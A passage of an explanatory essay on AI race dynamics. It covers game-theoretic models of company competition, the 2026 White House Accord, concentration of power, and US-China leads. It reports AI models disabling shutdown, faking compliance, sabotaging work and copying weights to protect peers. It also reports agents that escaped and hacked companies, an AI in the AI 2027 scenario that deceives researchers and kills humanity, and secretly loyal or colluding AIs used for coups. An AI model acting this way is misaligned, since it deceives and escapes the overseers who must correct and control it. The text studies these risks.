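A common rule at 0.06% would nearly halt capability research. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after 69 months each company has nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with. A government that could impose only a one-year delay would get a much smaller benefit, leaving a 47% chance of catastrophe. Even the strictest rule serves the companies' interests rather than society's, because it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner.

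Under the lottery, speed no longer affects who wins, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 under a common rule. Gan also tests the opposite change, in which companies still compete for the prize but count all the danger their own research adds. That alone lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Competing for the prize and ignoring some of the danger multiply each other's effects, because a company that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much private gain to justify going faster. Averaged over the two ways of separating these causes, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule.

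### Adding companies, publishing findings and slowing alone

Each additional company is another rival that could win the race, and it reduces the share of the total danger that each company controls. Both effects give companies less reason to wait.

| Racing companies | Benefit needed to justify another month | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
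|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The last row is probably exaggerated. Each company also spends 5% of its computing power on safety, so with four competitors none is left for customers. Real companies need customers to pay for their chips, but revenue earned during takeoff has no value in this model.

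The table also assumes that four companies are no more dangerous than two at the same pace. If each new company instead adds its own danger, more competition does not necessarily make every company race harder, but the total risk still rises with each company added, up to the five that Gan tested.

If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, the companies would slow to the pace the common rule would set, even if no one imposed it. No company could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each company's research would also speed up every other company's AI, so each would have to weigh all of the resulting danger.

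Publishing all findings immediately is nearly the opposite of Christiano's advice that companies should protect their algorithms before going further. The two views differ because Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings. Publication removes the reason to race among companies that all behave as the model assumes, but companies would be tempted to publish late or hold back their best ideas, which would revive part of the race. Complete and immediate publication is therefore more useful for understanding the race than as a policy.

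Restraint by one company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three. If one company cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit applied to all three would reduce the risk about four times as much.

The rivals might not slow down at all. In the baseline, they hardly react when one company slows down slightly, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. A voluntary promise by all three companies to follow the common pace would not hold either, because each could gain by breaking it.

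### How much the results depend on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so they are not findings about competition. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the contest sensitivity so that they would choose that share. The model then calculates what would happen under other rules. If a head start mattered half as much as in the baseline, three racing companies would take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe.

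The explanation also depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. On average, the contest then explains 44% of that drop, less than companies' failure to count the danger they create for one another. If companies learned nothing useful from safety research, even a common rule would not slow them, since delay would only prolong the danger.

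The speed of takeoff affects how hard companies race. The next table keeps contest sensitivity the same and varies how long takeoff lasts when companies use half their computing power for capability research. In every row, that level of use carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Takeoff with half of computing power on capability research | Share racing companies choose | Length of their takeoff | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
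|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 10% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 4% |

In this model, a short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous AI is riskier and companies have more to gain by getting through the period quickly. A technology that allows a fast takeoff therefore gives companies more reason to race, which makes the takeoff faster still. This effect depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does.

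### When rivals can see each other and respond

The companies in these models choose a plan and keep to it, whereas real companies can respond when they see a competitor slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum.

The safety threshold, which represents how much capability safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both AIs are below it. Once the stronger AI is above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk grows the further that AI rises above the threshold. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but if both advance together, both earn more.

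Suppose two companies are level and exactly at the threshold. If they race, both companies' profits grow by 10% a year. The threshold rises at 40% of their top speed, so if they keep pace with it, profits grow by 4% a year without any risk of disaster. Pacing is better for both if racing carries a risk of more than 6% a year. With a constant risk, the general condition is

annual risk of disaster > (1 − speed of safety progress ÷ top speed) × profit growth when both race

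Both companies may prefer pacing and still race. If one expects the other to race, pausing would cost it profits without removing the danger from its rival's AI. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities:

| Risk of disaster | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Low | Only racing |
| Intermediate | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each company expects |
| High | Only pacing |

When the risk is high, a company that is ahead would rather pause even if its rival keeps going. The danger comes from the stronger AI, so the leader can reduce the danger by waiting, at least until the rival catches up.

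Under pacing, a company that is behind still goes at full speed until it draws level with its rival. The leader may go some way above the threshold, but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. When the two are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until the threshold reaches them, and then advance with it. If they are level but much too far above it, they may race instead, because their existing AI would stay dangerous throughout a pause and a long wait for safety may no longer be worth it. In this model, then, companies are more likely to cooperate if they start before their AI has gone far beyond what anyone can make safe.

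Pacing is more likely when safety progress is faster and when companies are patient, since a patient company cares more about the later profits a disaster would destroy. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, they may get stuck racing if each expects the other to race.

Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. If a company can keep a new model secret, it can build a larger lead before a rival notices and responds, so it gains more by cheating. A company trying to pace itself would therefore need to know about its rivals' internal models, especially in a fast takeoff.

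### Stopping when nobody can be sure

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh use the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) to introduce a second model, in which two companies decide when to stop for good.

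In this model, only developing the technology further is dangerous, so the danger ends once both companies stop. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit even for a company whose rival has already stopped. At that point, either company can stop, knowing that the other will follow. The same holds for more than two companies, as long as all of them can see each other stop.

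The argument can fail if a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. When detection is very slow, a company may stop only for its rival to continue for so long that stopping was pointless. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. When detection is fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first. On average they go too far, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the delay.

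Whether companies stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. If each fears strongly enough that its rival is reckless and will never stop, even two sensible companies will race until disaster. With more trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With a great deal of trust, they are very unlikely to keep racing until disaster.

Moderately fast monitoring can be worse than either slower or faster monitoring. When detection is slow, a company that wants to end the race may have to stop first and hope its rival follows. With faster detection, it loses little by waiting until it sees its rival stop, but if both wait, neither stops. When detection is faster still, a company can stop first because it can expect its rival to respond promptly. Partial monitoring between companies that only half trust each other could therefore do harm, though *Racing to Ruin* does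 not show how fast monitoring would need to be in practice. Readers doubted whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice, which suggests that even a public announcement may not settle whether a company has slowed down.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Companies | What they choose | What creates the danger | What slows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number, sharing fixed resources | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Too little safety work | Fewer companies, or credible commitments |
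| Gan | Usually three, each with its own chips | A constant share of computing power for capability research | Every company's AI, until safety knowledge catches up | A common rule, or full publication |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two | Speed at every moment | The stronger AI getting ahead of safety | High risk and visible capabilities |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Two | When to stop permanently | Pushing the stronger AI further | Fast detection and trust |

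The most important disagreement is about what companies do when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh find that they slow down, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they may race even though success would on average leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that companies rush towards an expected loss under some conditions, which it calls the "suicide region".

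The results differ mostly because of what happens to the company in second place. The "suicide region" appears in races where the winner gets a large prize and everyone else gets little, so a company that waits may lose everything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the race has no finish line. A follower still earns profits and can catch up later, and a leader that pauses loses only part of its advantage.

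Which assumption is better may depend on takeoff speed. Today's companies look more like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since the runner-up keeps its customers and often regains first place within months. If takeoff were fast enough to give the first company a decisive strategic advantage, the race would have a winner, and high risk might no longer persuade anyone to stop. The same companies could then go from being able to pace themselves to each feeling it must race, a change that none of the models includes.

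The models also differ on how competitors respond when one company slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they slow down too. In Gan's model, they slow down a little or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a follower first rushes to catch up and only then slows down. If a competitor sped up after Anthropic delayed, that alone would not show whether restraint had failed.

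The evidence that more companies increase the danger comes from the first two models. In one, new companies split existing resources, as when researchers leave a large company to found a rival. In the other, they bring new chips. Risk rises in both cases, which makes the conclusion more believable, but neither model includes customers who leave a company after an accident or governments that intervene.

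### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not only for AI far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should establish:

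- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official who negotiated security agreements with companies, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use the firmer word "will" when they promise to meet regularly and set safety standards.

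Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favourably, as a step towards industry self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Self-regulation might improve safety practices, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

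In Gan's model, the accord cannot slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also put more into capability research. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. The reduction to 54% would be large, but the accord does not require companies to raise their safety share that much. Turning its four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

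The outside auditors might also help because they could see models that a company has not released, and hidden models make pacing difficult in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. But this would help only if competitors quickly learned what the auditors found, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

Companies could use the regular meetings to agree on a common pace. Competition law might prevent this, since competitors that agree to limit their development could be acting as a cartel. Amodei had already asked the government to waive these rules for safety work. Martin thinks Trump's signature might be a sign that the authorities would not enforce them, but it is unclear whether Trump meant that. Even if the government allowed an agreement, there would need to be a way to catch and punish companies that broke it.

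Martin's main criticism is that companies will move money, staff and computing power into safety only if doing so is as profitable as making their models more capable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, which makes turning down revenue expensive. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants regulation and strong legal liability to change the incentives to race. A class action against OpenAI over the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face is an early test of how much companies must pay when their agents cause harm.

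*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could help prevent even a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue, because smaller accidents and the worst disasters come from the same failures to make AI behave as intended. A company that expects to pay for the smaller accidents has a reason to fix those failures before it deploys a model. The accord does not change the companies' liability.

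## Does a dominant developer threaten everyone else?

Having fewer competitors might make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous, but it would also leave the winner with more power. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a private company might become more powerful than its own government.

Cotra begins by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to notice, and police may need drones to stop an assassin's drones. Eventually, every country's armed forces would depend on AI for protection against everyone else's.

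This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell AI of similar quality. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A bank that distrusted one company's AI could check it with another's. But in a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could soon become a capability gap so large that other AIs and ordinary institutions might be unable to detect or resist what the leader's AI was doing. Cotra says we would then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

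The police and the military would depend on a single supplier if the company sold its AI to the government. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government would be relying on the equivalent of foreign double agents. If the company instead kept its best AI to itself, it could use a vast superintelligent workforce to design weapons that threatened the US military.

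A developer would need factories, materials and time to build weapons, and a government would probably notice. Selling the government a disloyal AI would require none of these, because the government would install it voluntarily.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world. The company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. One of Cotra's readers thinks partial or full nationalisation is more likely, and also worries about that.

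A government can step in only if it notices the danger in time. It can learn little from public test scores about models a company keeps to itself, and an intelligence agency that already relied on the company's AI might have to use that AI to find out that something was wrong. Cotra's scenario is therefore most plausible if takeoff lasts months and governments start to depend on AI before they can supervise it.

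In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries more about governments, especially the Chinese Communist Party, but ranks AI companies next. The companies have large data centres, expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, whom they might manipulate. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, admits that the subject is awkward for him.

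### Seizing power with few helpers

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed help from many people, and any of them could refuse or warn others. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 1,000 helpers is almost certain to fail. If it needs 100, the chance that none of them refuses or warns others is about 37%, and if it needs ten, the chance is about 90%.

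Coups have always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Forethought's 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups describes how AI could remove this protection. AI could replace those soldiers and officials. It could also be secretly loyal to a few people while appearing to serve everyone. The most powerful AI might be available only to those few, so nobody else could use anything comparable to resist them.

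This applies to presidents and generals as well as chief executives. Amodei points out that autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people are often unwilling to be as cruel as a ruler wants. Democracies have rules against turning the army on their own citizens, but a few people operating AI weapons might get around those rules.

Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty by teaching it to behave normally until a particular moment and then help that person. Competition offers some protection, because rival companies have the skill to find such a loyalty and a commercial reason to expose it.

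The plotters would also risk losing power to the AI after a coup if its aims differed from theirs. They would have to trust it with weapons and institutions, and would have few people to watch over it. All of this suggests that fewer people would be able to stop a coup, but not how many executives or officials would attempt one.

### A single point of failure

A dominant developer could be dangerous even if everyone working there was honest. If its AI was misaligned and much stronger than every other AI, nothing could stop it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that having several developers would be safer in this respect. They also expected it to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least at first. That would give people more time to make AI safe.

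Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how much damage a single misaligned AI can do. In the table, each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned. In the last column, about half of that risk comes from a flaw that all three would share.

| | One AI | Three unrelated AIs | Three AIs that may share a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is misaligned | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| All are misaligned | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

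If well-behaved AIs can contain a misaligned one, disaster happens only when all of them are misaligned, so three unrelated AIs are far safer than one. But if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a disaster, three are more dangerous than one.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes a dangerous case in which it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, but remains very expensive to defend against it. The more independent actors have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, whether by accident, as blackmail or in a war.

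A shared flaw removes most of the benefit of having several AIs. It raises the chance that all three are misaligned from 0.1% to 5%. Adding a fourth or a tenth developer would leave the chance at about 5%. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw.

### Do rival companies' AIs fail together?

AI systems from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

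Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also erred in more similar ways, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, the strongest AIs will be the least useful for catching one another's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the agreement one would expect by chance:

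similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is a little under one half.

Goel and colleagues then had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model had scored higher, 51% against 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers. A company that uses a similar AI to check its own may therefore overrate it.

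The size of the problem is hard to judge, because whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would have expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same text and that their developers used similar training methods. But when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would exist even between unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about difficult questions, which many models get wrong.

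These tests also measure mistakes about facts and events, which may have little to do with an AI's aims. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tests behavior closer to the danger Cotra describes. Eight models from six developers acted to protect another model without being told to. They deliberately introduced errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply with instructions and copied model weights elsewhere. In some conditions they did this up to 99% of the time, and they did it more for models that had cooperated with them.

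According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be averse to harming other agents in general, or might have "something resembling AI solidarity". Protecting another model in a staged test is very different from joining it to overthrow a government, but the results count against any plan that relies on one AI to report another.

AIs would not need the same aims to cooperate against people. Cotra imagines that the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries are misaligned in different ways. They might still work together to remove both human governments, as they do in *AI 2027*. Bostrom observes that competition among modern humans did little to help other human species survive.

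He also considers a more hopeful possibility, in which many AIs compete to serve people, as companies compete for customers. That would probably require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever strong power was likely to win.

### Could openness prevent a monopoly?

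One way to stop a single developer from pulling ahead is for all developers to promptly release their code, algorithms and ideas. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom examines what would happen if they did. Elon Musk defended this approach when he helped found OpenAI, arguing that no small group could dominate if everyone had powerful AI.

Bostrom agreed that openness would make such a monopoly less likely, but he worried that it would also leave the leader no time to be careful. A developer might need six more months to make a finished AI controllable, or the safe version might run a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the delay or the slower speed. If many others had the same code, at least one of them would probably go ahead without the precautions. If each independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 27% with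 three developers and 88% with 20.

In Gan's model, full publication slows the race because no company can get ahead. But Gan assumes that all companies respond to danger in the same way, whereas Bostrom worried about the company that cares least about danger.

Openness might not even spread power widely. If chips were plentiful and a single new idea were enough to start a software intelligence explosion, a small group could add that idea to everything others had published. If research were secret, the group would first have to make all the earlier discoveries itself.

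Bostrom tentatively gave more weight to the lost chance to slow down than to the lower risk of monopoly. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, which can build trust without helping rivals build stronger AI. Developers might also publish their code early on and stop once AI becomes dangerous. But if they can stop whenever they like, their early openness doesn't guarantee that they will share the most powerful AI.

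### Merging the Western projects

A government could instead merge its country's developers into one project. That would end the race between them, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors can reduce risk. Merging them would also leave fewer security systems to defend, and the government could give all of them its best protection.

A single dominant developer might also be easier to supervise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors and a separate team that would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare plans for responding to theft of its model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

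Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that the benefits of a single project would be as large as they look. Regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The government could require strong security at several companies. A single project would be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

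Merging the companies would also pool their computing power. If three equal companies became one, the project would have three times as many chips as each had before. At the past growth rate of tenfold a year, tripling effective compute equals nearly six months of progress. Forethought notes that the project could use the resulting lead over China to slow down later. But merging might make takeoff faster, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China could find it politically difficult to stop.

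If the United States merged its AI projects, China might respond by merging its own, stealing model weights or blockading Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. In a 2025 paper, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American bid for exclusive control of advanced AI could provoke a cyberattack (summarised in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Bureaucracy and reduced competition could also slow the merged American project, so it is unclear whether the American lead would grow.

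Forethought's main objection is that too few people would have too much power. No Western competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would not need to sell its best AI to keep up with anyone. It would also probably work closely with the president. The government could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or ban the project from political lobbying. But a monopoly could abandon such rules and lose little, because its customers could not leave for a competitor.

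Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. This judgement depends partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who believed the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of 75% might accept a much greater risk of dictatorship if merging projects gave researchers more time.

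The number of projects may matter less than how well they are run. Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much stronger AI.

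### Sharing control between countries

An international project could have some of the advantages of a monopoly without giving one country full control. If a member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a design based on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. If the project had a monopoly, its members could pause development during an intelligence explosion, perhaps for a few months at a time, and ban especially dangerous uses of AI.

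The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block these decisions but would need at least five other founders to pass them.

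Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These safeguards are stronger than a voting rule because a government could not simply outvote or ignore them. But half of the computing power would be in the United States, which might try to disable the switches in a crisis. Forethought recognises that the United States might reject the idea, and suggests that each founding country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

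*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar US-led partnership with allies and private companies. It adds an agreement not to export advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation.

A Forethought note tentatively considers an international AI project the best feasible option, but raises concerns about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because a software intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be modest. The case for such an unusual institution is weaker if takeoff is gradual and several companies stay close in capability.

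### Can outsiders keep a leader in check?

Cotra prefers two rules that would leave companies separate. Under the first, a company would have to let anyone buy access to any model it used internally. Governments and competitors could then defend themselves with AI as good as the leader's.

Forethought has suggested a related rule that would require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If effective compute doubled every month, those models would be about three months and ten days behind the leader's best. A competitor that would otherwise be six months behind, with a 64th of the leader's effective compute, could then buy a model trained with a tenth.

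Cotra's rule would give others access to a model but not the chips to run it, so a company with 100 million copies at work could still overpower a ministry that could afford only a thousand. The rule could also help others copy or misuse the model. It would have prevented Anthropic from limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners while using it internally. Customers would also be no safer from a secretly disloyal AI if the leader's model was the only one good enough to inspect it.

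Cotra's second rule would deal with disloyalty more directly by requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to change this secretly. A company could still gain influence legally, for example through lobbying. The rule would also offer less protection against a government, which can change the law, and none if the training failed and the AI only pretended to obey.

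Both rules would need an outside body to check that companies complied. Inspectors would have to see which models a company used, how it trained them and how many copies it ran. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that such access is possible, but it was not an inspection of this kind, and the company could redact the findings. Later in a fast takeoff, inspectors might need the leader's own AI to understand its newest models, so they would be in a much better position if they started before then.

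Another solution would be to keep several companies equally advanced. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and concedes that it conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because a closer race leaves less slack for safety work.

A leader that used an eight-month lead for safety work would lose its dominance as its rivals caught up. If it kept advancing its AI instead, and effective compute doubled every month, it would have 256 times the effective compute of its nearest rival. Outsiders who allow a company to build a large lead are relying on it to use that lead for safety.

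A binding limit on every company's speed would give all of them time for safety work without requiring one company to be far ahead. Cotra's access and loyalty rules would not do this, since companies could follow both and still race.

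## What changes when the rival is another state?

A law that slowed every American AI company would not bind Chinese ones, which could then catch up. No regulator has authority over both countries. A government also has more to fear than a company does, since a rival state might use much better AI to win a war.

### The case for an American lead

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic says it wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, mainly because it fears repression by a government that no longer needs people to carry it out. Anthropic also argues that the lead matters militarily, since the Chinese army already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American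 infrastructure.

In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States has cracked down on chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of foreign data centres. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to strengthen their computer defences and set the rules for advanced AI.

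In the other version, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts its slightly weaker AI faster in its economy and army, and supplies cheap models and data centres to much of the world. Anthropic therefore thinks China could gain the advantage even if the best model were still American. Anthropic avoids calling the contest a race because the word suggests a finish line.

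Anthropic also expects near parity to make AI less safe. Companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful as American ones. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting past safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

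These figures are good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence. The agents that escaped and hacked other companies in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American developer.

Amodei concludes from the danger of repression that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants American companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes putting outside evaluators in companies, agreeing on limits among developers in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He would keep the export controls on chips while talking to China.

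### How a lead could pay for a slowdown

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed very little about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models because they are more capable.

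A lead over China could provide the extra time. If the United States were 12 months ahead and China kept up its present pace, American developers could stop for 12 months, or work at half speed for 24, before China caught up. The table shows how long different leads would last.

| American lead | Complete pause | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
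| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

However the United States spreads out the slowdown, the total delay cannot exceed its lead unless China slows down too. China might slow down unintentionally if its developers depend on copying American models. Tighter export controls could also slow it down.

A country that used its whole lead for safety work would also give up its military advantage. If the United States did this, it would end up level with China, which Anthropic wants to avoid.

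The larger lead may also arrive too late. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national security site, that American companies were about six months ahead of China. Anthropic hopes for a US lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that AI would probably automate AI research in about 2028, and by November his group had moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher up to 2027. The most important time to slow down might therefore come before new chip controls had widened the gap much.

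Lifland, replying to Amodei on 1 December, argued that even two years would be too short. Amodei had written that people could make the risks of AI "very small" if they made the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years, because developers are far from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

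A lead of a year or two could allow enough time for most of the necessary work if Amodei is right about alignment, but it would mainly determine which country lost control first if Lifland is right.

### The choice in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, shows how hard it might be to use a short lead to work on safety. In the scenario, a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, leads its American competitors by three to nine months. China gathers its new chips in one centre, which holds about a tenth of the world's computing power for AI. China's software still falls behind, so in early 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

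Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research into how models work internally. They suspect the finished research would have exposed the AI's real aims. The story leaks, and the public is furious. A few executives and defence officials have to choose between carrying on and going back to a weaker model. The evidence against the AI is alarming but inconclusive, China is only a few months behind, and the people making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

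In one ending, they carry on. The government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces, and the AI keeps citing the Chinese threat as a reason to give it more responsibility. It helps build a large robot industry. Once there are enough robots, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

In the other ending, the United States merges its leading projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined team switches to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read, then works out how to align it. A committee of officials and OpenBrain executives ends up controlling the future, and uses that power fairly well. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the American side gives it a share of the resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

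The slowdown succeeds because researchers make a breakthrough in the short time they have. Merging the projects also gives OpenBrain more computing power. If the breakthrough had taken three years, the same decision would have let China overtake OpenBrain. Even this happier ending leaves a small committee in charge of the world. The scenario is fiction, so it can't show which choice is safer, but it shows how a leader could see clear warning signs and still find reasons to continue.

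### An agreement with China

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the United States would have five main options. Some have the same letters as Greenblatt's plans, but they are different plans.

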